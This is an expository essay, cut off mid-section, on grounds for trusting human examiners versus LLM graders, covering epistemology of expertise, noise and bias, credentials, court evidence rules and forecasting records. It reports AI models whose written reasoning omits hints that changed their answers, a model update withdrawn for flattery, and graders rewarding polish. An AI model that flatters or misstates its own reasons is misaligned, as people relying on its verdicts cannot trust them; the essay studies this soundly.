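# Grounds for trusting human experts and automated judges, and who answers for their verdicts

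## Relying on a judgement one cannot check

People often accept expert verdicts they cannot check, as when a patient accepts a diagnosis from a doctor or a student accepts a grade from an examiner. These verdicts are judgements, meaning that no agreed rule or calculation settles the case. But the patient and the student do know something about the judge. The doctor is licensed and has been right before, and the examiner is presumably trying to get the mark right. Such facts are grounds for trust, because they make it reasonable to accept a verdict one cannot check. The puzzle is an old one, and in Plato's *Charmides* Socrates wonders how anyone could tell a real doctor from a pretender. It now also applies to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, which give grades and assessments too.

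Suppose an exam candidate has written a four-page essay on why the First World War broke out, for a maximum of 30 marks. An examiner with fifteen years of experience marks it against a rubric, a written list of criteria with points or levels for each. An LLM grader, a large language model prompted or trained to score work, gets the same essay and rubric. Unlike a multiple-choice paper, the essay has no answer key that would lead every marker to the same total. The rubric keeps the top band for a sustained argument, and two careful readers can agree about every sentence in the essay and still disagree about whether its argument is sustained. But the mark is more than a matter of taste. It would be acceptable for one examiner to give 19 and another 21, while marks of 9 and 27 would mean that something had gone wrong.

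### Reasons about the expert

The candidate, her parents and the university that wants to see her grade are all in the position that *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes. An expert, A, has evidence for some proposition *p*, and a layperson, B, does not, but B may have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe *p*. Here *p* might be "this essay deserves 18 out of 30", and B's reasons might be that the exam board appointed A and that A read the script.

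B may never have made the inquiry that produced A's evidence, and may lack the competence to make it. B may also be unable to assess the evidence, or even to understand how it supports the conclusion. Hardwig uses himself as an example. He struggled unsuccessfully with freshman calculus, so he suspects that he could never possess the evidence for relativity, however long he worked at it.

Hardwig holds that B's belief is still rational. A complex culture has far more knowledge than any one member can acquire, so if rational belief required first-hand evidence, most of what everybody believes would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their culture learned more. He also thinks that insisting on one's own judgement usually makes things worse. A patient who reads up a little and then diagnoses himself ends up with a cruder belief than the doctor's. Checking up on the doctor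 is sensible, but the patient does this by asking other doctors, so he still depends on experts. B then relies on C's reasons for thinking that A has reasons, which makes the chain of dependence longer.

Hardwig's claim that B's reasons are not evidence for *p* at all is contested. He argues that the case for *p* is no stronger after B learns that A has evidence, and that a chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who has looked into the matter. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, replies that B's good reason to believe the expert is itself a kind of evidence. Ordinary usage favours Almassi, since people do call testimony evidence. But Hardwig had already said in a footnote that most of his points hold so long as B's reasons depend on A's, and it is hard to deny that they do. If the examiner marked the last forty scripts half asleep, she still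 has her certificate and her fifteen years of experience, but they no longer link her mark to anything she found in this essay.

So someone at the end of the chain must have done the inquiry. This requirement matters for the LLM grader because Hardwig identifies experts by their sustained and systematic inquiry, and deliberately leaves open whether their views are true.

### Two experts who disagree

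Hardwig's account of how a layperson defers to an expert offers little help when two experts disagree. He briefly acknowledges this problem, with the example of a patient who faces conflicting medical opinions, but sets it aside. Goldman (2001) takes it up in *Experts*. Suppose the examiner gives the essay 18 and the LLM grader gives it 25, and the candidate's mother, who last wrote a history essay thirty years ago, has to decide which mark to believe. She is a novice in Goldman's sense because either she has no opinion on the question or she doesn't trust her opinion enough to use it to decide between the judges. Unlike a second historian, she can't settle the matter by reading the essay and seeing which judge came closer to her own view.

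She can still look for indirect evidence, however. Goldman compares her with a juror who listens to two eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime, but he can find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. Goldman lists five sources of evidence that might help her assess experts in a similar way, without claiming that the list is complete. The right-hand column below applies them to the essay.

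| Goldman's source of evidence | What the mother could look at |
|---|---|
| The arguments each expert gives, for their own view and against the rival's | The examiner's comments and the grader's written explanation |
| Agreement from other experts | Marks from a second examiner, or from other language models |
| Appraisals by people qualified to rate the experts, including credentials | The examiner's degree and certification; an outside body's assessment of the grader |
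| Interests and biases | Whether the examiner knows the school; whether the grader's seller also tested it |
| Track record | How earlier marks from each judge fared on appeal |

Of these sources of evidence, only the arguments concern the essay itself; the rest concern the judges, so a novice can hope to use them. An expert's argument tends to rest on what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth an outsider cannot establish, whereas anyone may be able to see a conflict of interest. Each source has its own weaknesses. Agreement among experts, for instance, counts for less when they are copying one another.

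Goldman thinks Hardwig conceded too much in later work by calling the layperson's reliance blind. A novice who lacks an expert's reasons can still have grounds for thinking that one expert's reasons are better than another's. Goldman also defines expertise differently, as having a substantial stock of true beliefs in a field and the skill to reach true answers to new questions. Whether someone has this expertise is a matter of fact, separate from their reputation for it, and the novice mostly sees the reputation.

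If the LLM grader's marks were regularly right, it would have at least the performance that Goldman's definition requires. Whether it met Hardwig's definition would also depend on the inquiry behind those marks.

### Reliance and trust

Apart perhaps from the arguments, everything in Goldman's list could be used to choose between two thermometers. This suggests that having reasons to believe a source is not enough to count as trusting it, and Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, makes this objection to Hardwig's formula. If B knows that A has good reasons, justified belief links the two, so trust is needed only where B cannot establish this. Hardwig's later paper moves in the same direction, giving more weight to the character of the people one depends on.

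*Trust and Antitrust* (Baier, 1986) distinguishes trust from mere reliance. One can rely on people's habits, or on their fear of being caught, but trusting them, for Baier, means relying on their good will. Her example is the philosopher Kant, whose walks were so regular that his neighbours set their clocks by him. Had he overslept, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he owed them nothing in the matter. Those who trust "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". An actual clock is a plainer case of mere reliance, since if it stops, its owner is late and annoyed, but nobody has wronged her.

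*Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that later philosophers mostly kept the idea of being betrayed by someone we trust but dropped the idea of being let down. The milder phrase is worth keeping because "betrayed" would be a strong word for some failures, such as when an examiner lets a candidate down by skimming a script late at night.

*Introduction* (Dormandy, 2020), a survey of the literature on trust, explains the difference between trust and reliance using two kinds of expectation. One can expect *that* someone will wash the dishes, because he usually does, and one can expect it *of* him, because it is his turn. Either can be present without the other. Some social scientists hold that trust is only the first kind, a prediction, which would mean a school can trust an LLM grader as fully as it trusts a person. Most philosophers answer that prediction alone is mere reliance, because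 someone who only predicts is in no position to feel let down when the prediction fails. Dormandy acknowledges that people also speak of trusting shelves and software, but sets that usage aside.

The distinction matters even when the mark is correct. Hinchman writes in *Disappointed Yet Unbetrayed* that a person can do exactly what another trusted her to do and still betray the trust, for instance if she acts only under coercion. An examiner who awards an essay 18 without reading it, and happens to be right, seems to betray the candidate's trust in this way, because the candidate was counting on somebody to read her work.

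Real dealings mix reliance and trust. Baier's shopkeeper guards his food against poisoners because he wants his profits, and his customers rely on that; they may also trust him not to want them harmed. Similarly, a candidate can rely on the examiner's wish to keep her contract and trust her to care about being fair. Much about the LLM grader can be predicted, but it is harder to say what one may expect *of* anybody. That is a question of accountability, because the people to consider are those who chose the system and put it to work.

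### Accuracy, bias, noise and validity

Prediction can at least be measured. Suppose, with invented figures, that a panel of senior examiners argues over the essay for an afternoon and settles on 20, which everyone agrees to treat as the true mark. Five examiners then mark the essay separately, and the LLM grader marks it five times.

| | Marks out of 30 | Average | Bias | Noise (standard deviation) | Mean squared error |
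|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examiners | 14, 17, 18, 22, 24 | 19 | −1 | 3.6 | 13.8 |
| One LLM grader, five runs | 24, 25, 25, 25, 26 | 25 | +5 | 0.6 | 25.4 |

Accuracy is closeness to the true mark. Kahneman, the psychologist who wrote the book *Noise* (2021) with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, divides the shortfall in two in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*. Bias is the average error, and noise is the variability of the errors. "Bias" here is a statistical term, as *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence* stresses, and does not mean discrimination. The two parts add up neatly. Squaring each error and averaging the squares gives the bias squared plus the noise squared:

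mean squared error = bias² + noise²

For the examiners that is 1 + 12.8 = 13.8, and for the grader 25 + 0.4 = 25.4. The grader is much more consistent, since its verdicts on the same essay hardly vary, but it is less accurate. Measurement theorists call consistency "reliability", which can cause confusion because epistemologists call a source reliable when it is often right.

Unlike bias, noise can be measured without knowing the right answers. Without the panel's 20, the bias column could not be calculated, but the noise column would not change. An organisation can measure noise by giving the same case to many people who work independently. *Noise* calls this a noise audit.

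Their best-known audit took place at an insurance company. About 50 specialists priced realistic, routine cases, such as insuring a financial firm against fraud, according to Kahneman's account in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019). The audit measured disagreement by taking two underwriters at random and dividing the difference between their premiums by the average of the two. For example, the premiums of $9,500 and $16,700 in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem* differ by $7,200, which is 55% of their $13,100 average. The median difference in the audit was also 55%, according to the passage that Arnold Kling quotes in his review for Econlib. The 828 executives surveyed, who came from a range of industries, typically expected 10%. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* reports a figure of 43% for the company's claims adjusters.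 The five invented examiners differ by about 25% on the same measure, less than either group of real experts.

Kling also describes the book's three sources of noise. Some examiners are harsher than others overall (level noise). Some are harsh on particular kinds of essay, perhaps flamboyant ones, and easy on others (pattern noise). The same examiner may also mark the same script differently on different days (occasion noise). The comparison in the table above is therefore not quite fair, because five runs of one grader can show only occasion noise, while five examiners show all three kinds. A fairer comparison would use five different graders, or ask one examiner to mark the essay five times without recognising it.

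Prospect's *Signal failure* objects to the word "noise", because to call variation noise, one has to know what the signal is. The objection has some force for essays, since the examiner who gave 24 may have seen a merit that the others missed, and averaging would hide it. Sibony limits the term to *unwanted* variability, and his example is two doctors with different diagnoses, at least one of whom must be wrong. When examiners disagree about an essay, it is not certain that any of them is wrong. Still, a candidate has a fair complaint if her place at university depends on which examiner marked her script, whether or not a true mark exists.

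Validity is the degree to which a score measures what it should measure. A grader that awarded a mark for every fifty words would be consistent, and it might look accurate on a batch of essays where the longer ones happened to be better. But its scores would measure length, and the fault would show as soon as a candidate padded her essay and got a higher mark for it.

### How an LLM grader works

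Someone first writes a prompt that states the task, gives the rubric, specifies the form of the answer and perhaps includes a few essays with marks that examiners have already agreed. A program adds the candidate's essay to the prompt and passes both to the model, which splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program selects one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The answer usually contains a score and an explanation, and the program copies the score into a mark sheet.

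The model produces text in order, so an explanation that comes after the score cannot have contributed to it. Many designers therefore ask for the reasoning first, although the score still may not follow from it. Other designs ask the model which of two essays is better instead of having it score them.

Sibony recommends algorithms as a cure for noise because an algorithm gives the same judgements as long as it doesn't change, but he warns that it may be biased. He is right about the noise for a fixed formula, but an LLM grader fits the description less well. It often selects tokens partly at random, so a second run can give a different mark, and a new version of the model or a reworded rubric can shift every mark at once. If one grader marks the whole country and overrates every essay by five marks, the ranking of candidates doesn't change, but if it overrates only the fluent essays, the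 errors all favour the same candidates and there are no harsher graders to offset them.

Automated graders mark people's work, but developers also use them to score the output of other AI systems, on questions that have no single right answer and in quantities that no team of human readers could get through. They are also used in training, where the model writes an answer, the grader scores it, and the training algorithm uses the score as a reward signal, adjusting the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. A grader that favours long essays gives a candidate a few marks too many when it marks an exam, but when its scores are used as the reward, it produces a model that writes at length.

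## Credentials and persuasive explanations

A mother choosing between the examiner's 18 and the LLM grader's 25 will probably start with their qualifications. The examiner has a history degree and a certificate from the exam board. The company that sells the grader advertises that the underlying model passed a professional exam for teachers. Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement. Established authorities certify a trainee once she has shown that she has mastered the methods they regard as fundamental and that she knows, or at least believes, what they regard as the field's basic facts. Her certificate is therefore no more reliable than the authorities are competent.

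### A certificate in astrology

An institute of astrology could run its examinations impeccably. Candidates would study for three years, sit unseen papers under supervision and cast charts for two examiners who didn't know whose work they were marking. Nobody could buy a pass. The certificate would be good evidence that its holder does astrology the way the institute's astrologers do it, but no evidence that she can tell a client whether to change jobs, because the people who set the exam can't do that either.

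Thomas Grundmann, in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, makes a similar point about teaching. People have successfully taught astrology, phrenology and alchemy, in that their pupils learned to apply the doctrines to new cases and often became teachers themselves. If successful teaching means that pupils gain real knowledge, a layperson can't tell whether it has succeeded. Teaching astrology also counts as successful if pupils only have to learn what passes for knowledge.

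Some real professions may be more like the astrologers than their certificates suggest. Goldman cites a 1994 critique in which the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that the expertise of mental health professionals was very much in doubt despite their credentials. For a credential to carry weight, someone further up the chain must have been right about things that outsiders could eventually see for themselves. Goldman argues that once some experts have proved themselves in this way, the people they train plausibly have similar knowledge and methods. The examiner's chain leads back to senior examiners, and it is less clear what anyone ever checked their marks against.

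### From certificate to competence

Even with competent certifiers, the step from "she passed" to "she is probably right about this essay" needs at least four premises:

1. The test samples the field, so that passing it takes the skills the field requires.
2. Success on the tested tasks carries over to untested ones.
3. The holder is still the same judge who took the test.
4. The certifier can withdraw the certificate from a holder who turns out to be incompetent.

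Suppose the examiner qualified by marking twenty practice scripts whose marks her senior colleagues had already settled. She had never seen the scripts, so she had to mark them well to pass. But a language model may have seen its exam questions and their answers in its training text. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested for this by writing new problems to match a popular set of school maths questions. Some models' accuracy dropped by up to 8%, although the strongest models lost little. Developers can also take a test repeatedly. Singh and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on a popular ranking site before releasing Llama 4. The examiner's certificate would mean less if she could have taken the test 27 times and submitted only her best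 result.

Even an exam passed honestly tests only some of the tasks. Someone who marks essays on the First World War well can probably mark essays on the Treaty of Versailles, and exam boards count on this. Assuming the same of models is riskier. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile on the US bar exam, but Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, estimated that among people who passed, it would rank at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays. GPT-4 is long out of date, but a client who relied on the 90th percentile figure would have misjudged its legal writing.

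ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that test whether a system can work out unfamiliar rules, gives more recent evidence. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, recount that OpenAI's o3 model reached 87%, close to the human level, and that models scored very low again once the puzzles were updated. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the third version in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%, but in September the foundation measured 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. So models could improve quickly, but a high score on one version was a poor guide to how a model would do on the next. A more basic problem with the LLM grader is that passing an exam shows that a model can write good answers, not that it can mark other people's.

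Grundmann notes that certificates mainly reflect past competence, citing Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later disputed that a virus causes AIDS. People usually change slowly, and their colleagues may notice, but a provider can change a model overnight without changing its name. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable, which would be a serious fault in a grader.

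The system tested may also differ from the one the customer uses. Oliveira and colleagues point out that public access to a model doesn't guarantee the level of reasoning behind its published scores. Scores also depend on the software around the model. The ARC Prize Foundation measured 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in its standard set-up and, on the same day, 99.9% in a set-up that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. A meaningful certificate for an LLM grader would therefore have to specify the model version, prompt, rubric and settings, and lapse when any of them changed.

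The last premise is that the board can withdraw a certificate. If it can drop an examiner who marks badly, she has a reason to keep up her standards, and a certificate still in force is better evidence than one issued fifteen years ago and never reviewed. Nobody can revoke a benchmark score. A benchmark's maintainers can correct or retire it, but a company can go on quoting the old result. No bar association could strike off GPT-4, because none had admitted it to practice. OpenAI did withdraw its own faulty update, but it acted as the manufacturer, not as an independent certifier.

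An exam board could solve much of this problem by testing a fixed version of the grader on its own unpublished scripts and retesting it after every change. But the board would then be relying on the grader's scored past performance, and the teachers' exam would hardly matter.

### What courts require of experts and machines

American courts often face the mother's problem, because jurors hear experts whose work they can't check. From 1923 to 1993 the governing test came from *Frye v. United States*, which required the principle behind scientific testimony to have "gained general acceptance" in its field. Goldman points out that this test relies on other experts. The astrology institute could easily show that astrologers accept astrology, so the result depended heavily on what a judge counted as the field.

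In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court gave judges several criteria for assessing the reliability of expert testimony, none of them necessary or sufficient. General acceptance is still one, and like peer review it relies on the opinions of other experts. But judges can also ask whether anyone has tested the method and how often it goes wrong, and astrologers would find those criteria much harder to meet. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now contains the reliability requirements.

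Output from an AI system can get around this gate. Suppose the candidate sues the exam board, and a school clerk who pasted the essay into the LLM grader testifies that the grader gave it 25. Rule 702 would apply if an expert witness had used the grader to reach her opinion, but it doesn't clearly apply to the clerk, who is not offering an expert opinion of his own. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, worries about cases like this, such as when a witness presenting a facial recognition result merely "pressed the button". It doubts that the rule against hearsay would help, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT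 concluded the defendant was guilty.

The committee's answer was a new Rule 707, which would hold such output to the standards of Rule 702.

| | *Frye* | *Daubert* and Rule 702 | Draft Rule 707, as revised in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Scientific expert testimony | Expert testimony | AI output that a party offers without an expert |
| What the party must show | General acceptance in the field | Sufficient facts, reliable methods, reliable application to the case | The same |
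| Who vouches for it | Other experts in the field | The expert witness, whose methods the judge assesses | Ordinarily an expert who can explain the system |
| Status | No longer the federal test | In force | Not in force |

The proposal has stalled. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting. The committee then heard testimony at two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' agenda book. The American Association for Justice feared that the rule would cover routine evidence such as surveillance footage and geolocation data. Other commenters worried that poorer litigants couldn't afford the technical experts.

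In May 2026 the committee decided not to recommend action for now, revised the text and planned further study. The abstract of Bellin's article goes further, saying the proposal "did not survive" public comment. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), panellists at the committee's 15 October meeting struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project. Even if they revive it, no version could take effect for more than three years, according to a May estimate in Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

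The commenters also disagreed about whether an expert should always have to vouch for the system. Some thought unbiased validation tests could be enough, but the revised draft allows alternatives to an expert only in exceptional circumstances. Both the draft and Rule 702 require the party to show not only a credential but also that the method was reliable in the case at hand. Grundmann similarly distinguishes being an expert from making a particular judgement that manifests expertise. For example, a certified examiner can still be biased about a particular essay.

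### Explanations that persuade

Both judges in the example also give reasons. The examiner writes comments in the margin, and the LLM grader writes three tidy paragraphs. Goldman describes two ways an expert's argument can justify a listener in accepting its conclusion.

In direct argumentative justification, the listener sees for herself that the premises are true and support the conclusion. Suppose the grader explains that the essay's argument is sustained because it weighs the alliance system against German war planning. The mother can find both topics in the essay, but she needed an examiner to judge whether the discussion amounts to a sustained argument.

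Indirect argumentative justification relies on how well the experts argue. Suppose one side has a rebuttal to every reason offered for the 18, while the other has no reply to the reasons offered for the 25. The mother can't tell whether the rebuttals are sound, but she may infer that the side with the answers knows more and is therefore more likely to be right. Goldman regards this as a reasonable but inconclusive indicator. He puts much less weight on how quickly and smoothly someone responds, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. He also cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that an expert's demeanour is an especially bad guide where people pay well for it.

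The worth of smoothness as a cue depends on how much more common it is among people who know the subject:

odds of expertise after hearing a smooth answer = odds before × (share of experts who are smooth ÷ share of non-experts who are smooth)

As an invented example, if 80% of experts and 40% of non-experts give smooth answers, a smooth answer doubles the odds that the speaker is an expert, so an even chance becomes two in three. But if a language model's explanations are smooth 99% of the time, whether its mark is right or wrong, the mother learns nothing from a smooth explanation about whether the mark is right. Oliveira and colleagues argue that training models by rewarding likely next words favours coherent and plausible text over true text. Training on people's ratings could make this worse if the raters prefer polished answers, since it would create something like Brewer's market for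 demeanour.

Oliveira and colleagues had people evaluate the answers of several models over three rounds. The evaluators often failed to distinguish criteria such as correctness, relevance and consistency. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and accepted wrong answers that were well formed. The result is suggestive, but the researchers changed both the tasks and the scoring sheets between rounds, so it is hard to know how much of the change was due to the denser tasks.

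Some details remain useful because an outsider can check them. If the LLM grader quotes a sentence from the essay, the mother can see whether the candidate wrote it. This check is worthwhile because Oliveira and colleagues cite reports that AI assistants misquote and fabricate sources in fluent text.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A sound explanation may have nothing to do with how the judge reached the mark. If untidy handwriting put the examiner off and she then wrote that the argument was thin, her comment could be true without being the reason for the 18.

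*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with general theories about why someone would do such a thing. In several studies, outsiders who had only read a description of the situation gave much the same explanations as the participants. Such theories are often correct, so an examiner who says she took marks off for a missing conclusion may well be right.

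Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning it wrote before answering mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so a reader who took length as a sign of care would have been misled.

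Planted hints are a hard test, however. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) used ordinary questions in reversed pairs, such as whether one place is south of another and then the other way round. It measured how often models produced plausible arguments for the same answer both times, though the two answers contradict each other. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. All these models are now more than a year old, and it is unclear how far the figures apply to essays, where a grader can find respectable reasons for a wide range of marks.

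An explanation from an examiner or an LLM grader may leave out something that influenced the mark, but an exam board can investigate this more easily in the LLM. It can submit the same essay many times, with and without a note that the candidate's teacher expects top marks, then compare the marks and search the explanations for any mention of the teacher. This test is harder to run on an examiner, who would remember the essay.

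### Whether a novice can use such evidence

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that Goldman's criteria fail novices where they most need help, because applying the criteria well takes expertise they lack. He expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are good debaters too. Grundmann is similarly doubtful, because a quack may argue as well as an expert, and if only *good* objections count, it takes an expert to recognise them.

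According to Levy, persistent disputes have people with excellent credentials on both sides, so credentials don't settle them. For instance, Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, supported the campaign to cast doubt on climate science. Levy compares the novice to an expert who judges a field other than her own. If a virologist is unreliable about the economic costs of lockdowns, someone with no relevant training is unlikely to do better at deciding which virologist to believe.

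Levy thinks credentials have some use, because they let people extend trust they already have, for example from a university to its graduates. This works if the university deserves the trust. But someone who trusts an astrology institute can extend that trust to its graduates in the same way, and checking their certificates more carefully would not help.

Goldman would reply that some expertise produces results anyone can see. Levy accepts this for simple cases, such as a mechanic who fits brake pads that work, but notes that disputes such results could settle tend not to last. Grundmann replies instead that laypeople can rely on how science selects its members. When science works properly, it requires training, rewards rigour and exposes researchers to criticism from rivals. A layperson can therefore presume that scientists are at least minimally competent, and she can accept the view most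 of them share. She should drop the presumption if she learns that the standards have broken down, as they did in Soviet biology under Lysenko.

This still looks like the trust Levy describes, which people place in an institution and extend to its members. But Grundmann identifies things an outsider can sometimes find out, such as whether the institution tolerates criticism.

The mother probably trusts the exam board already. If the board adopts the LLM grader, she may come to trust the grader because the board does, as she did the examiner. She would see the same mark sheet whether the board had tested the system thoroughly or had only read the sales brochure. Levy proposes improving the signals that people rely on. He compares this to the rise of trade associations and stock exchanges, which helped buyers once they could no longer know sellers by personal reputation. An outside body that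 tested graders on fresh scripts, and withdrew its approval when they failed, could help the mother in a similar way.

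## Track records where outcomes become known

An astronomer predicts that the sun will go dark over a town at 11:42 on a certain morning. Few people in the town could follow the calculation, but all of them can see whether the eclipse comes. Goldman uses an eclipse to show that a statement can be esoteric when an expert makes it and easy for anyone to check later. Someone who has watched ten such predictions come true has good reason to believe the eleventh, even if she knows no astronomy.

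A record of verdicts scored against known outcomes is the most direct ground for trust because it shows how often the judge was right without relying on a chain of certifiers. An astrology institute could run perfect exams and still do badly when someone counts its graduates' correct predictions.

Nothing will happen next year to show whether the candidate's essay deserved 18 or 25. But if she applies to university, an admissions tutor who predicts how well she will do there can find out within a year or two whether the prediction was right.

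Huang notes in *Track Records* that philosophers often treat track records as the gold standard for identifying experts, and she explains why they are hard to use. Laypeople see only a fraction of what an expert has believed, and often can't tell which of those beliefs were right. Even an accurate record can mislead if the expert takes on only the hardest questions. A tutor who handles the borderline applicants will make more mistakes than a colleague who handles the obvious ones.

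Interpreting a record also requires a baseline. A forecaster in the Sahara who predicts a dry day every day will nearly always be right, but anyone could do the same. When judges give probabilities, researchers often use the Brier score. They take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), square it, and average the results over all the questions. Someone who gives rain a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

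### Experts against formulas

The university could leave its prediction to the tutor or to a formula. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl call the first method clinical and the second mechanical. In the clinical method a person thinks the case over, perhaps with colleagues, while in the mechanical method a fixed procedure, such as an equation, turns the data into a prediction.

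The psychologist Paul Meehl made the comparison between clinical and statistical prediction famous in a 1954 book that reviewed about 20 studies, mostly of clinical psychologists predicting outcomes such as academic success or violence. According to *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), the statistical predictions were more accurate in almost every case, even though the formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had.

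In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average. Kahneman and Klein give the breakdown: the formula was better in 63 studies, the two methods were about equal in 65, and the clinicians were better in 8. Saying that formulas beat experts slightly overstates this result, because nearly half of the studies found little difference. But when the two are equally accurate, the formula still has an advantage because experts usually cost more.

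Some psychologists objected that a formula describes groups, while a patient is an individual. Gordon Allport argued in the 1940s that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of reoffending. He was right that this doesn't follow logically, since other facts about the delinquent may change the odds. But someone who trusts a doctor because 90% of her past diagnoses were right is also applying a past frequency to a new case. If Allport's objection ruled out the formula, it would also rule out most reasons for trusting the doctor.

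### Why a copy of the judge can beat the judge

The formulas in these studies are often very simple. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes one that predicted how the psychology faculty at the University of Oregon would rate its graduate students a few years after admission. It used the students' entrance test scores, their undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their colleges. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.38 with the later ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The admissions committee's own ratings had a correlation of 0.19, although only 23 of the 111 students could be included in that comparison.

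Neither figure is impressive. One dean told Dawes that "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes replied that explaining 16% of the variation is better than explaining 4%, and asked why anyone was so sure that the rest was predictable.

A formula fitted only to a judge's verdicts, with no data on outcomes, can predict those outcomes better than the judge. Researchers call this bootstrapping. Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinical psychologists to decide from 11 personality test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, he then found the weights on the 11 scores that best reproduced that psychologist's verdicts. Dawes reports that 26 of the 29 resulting formulas predicted the actual diagnoses better than the psychologists they were modeled on.

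For example, a tutor might generally give grades twice as much weight as references. Tired on a Friday afternoon, she might give a glowing reference more weight than usual, and on Monday she might be strict because the last applicant was brilliant. A formula fitted to hundreds of her decisions would capture her general policy but leave out these variations, which are called occasion noise. Kahneman and Klein think noise is the only plausible explanation of Goldberg's result.

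Dawes is less sure that the copy contains much of the judge's wisdom. He and Bernard Corrigan tested formulas with random weights, fixing only the direction of each weight so that higher grades always counted in an applicant's favour. They also tested formulas with equal weights. The table shows the average correlation with the true outcome in five studies.

| What was predicted | Judges | Formulas copied from the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
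|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values of ellipses in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own, and equal weights did better in every row. The exact weights matter surprisingly little if all the factors are on a common scale, such as how far an applicant is above or below average, and each one counts in the right direction.

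People still have to choose the factors a formula uses, and often measure them. Dawes cites a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded several features and then rated the overall severity. A formula that combined the coded features predicted how long the patients lived, but the doctors' overall ratings didn't, because the doctors combined the features poorly.

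The one published exception Dawes knew of involved bankers. Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to pick which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt. On average they classified 74% of the firms correctly, against 72% for formulas modelled on their judgments. When Goldberg reanalysed the data after rescaling some lopsided financial ratios, most of the formulas came out ahead. A single ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 80% correctly. The reanalysis shows that a researcher's technical choice can change the result of such a comparison.

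### Two decades of political forecasts

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist and political scientist, ran the best-known test of expert forecasters. At 30, while serving on a committee on American-Soviet relations, he noticed that renowned experts often contradicted one another and ignored counterarguments. He then collected forecasts from 284 experts, who averaged more than 12 years' experience, according to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019). The project took 20 years and produced 82,361 probability estimates.

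Each question offered three outcomes, as Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment*. For example, economic growth could be below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between. The experts divided ten points among the three according to how likely they thought each was. This ruled out vague predictions, such as "tensions may rise", so Tetlock could score every answer.

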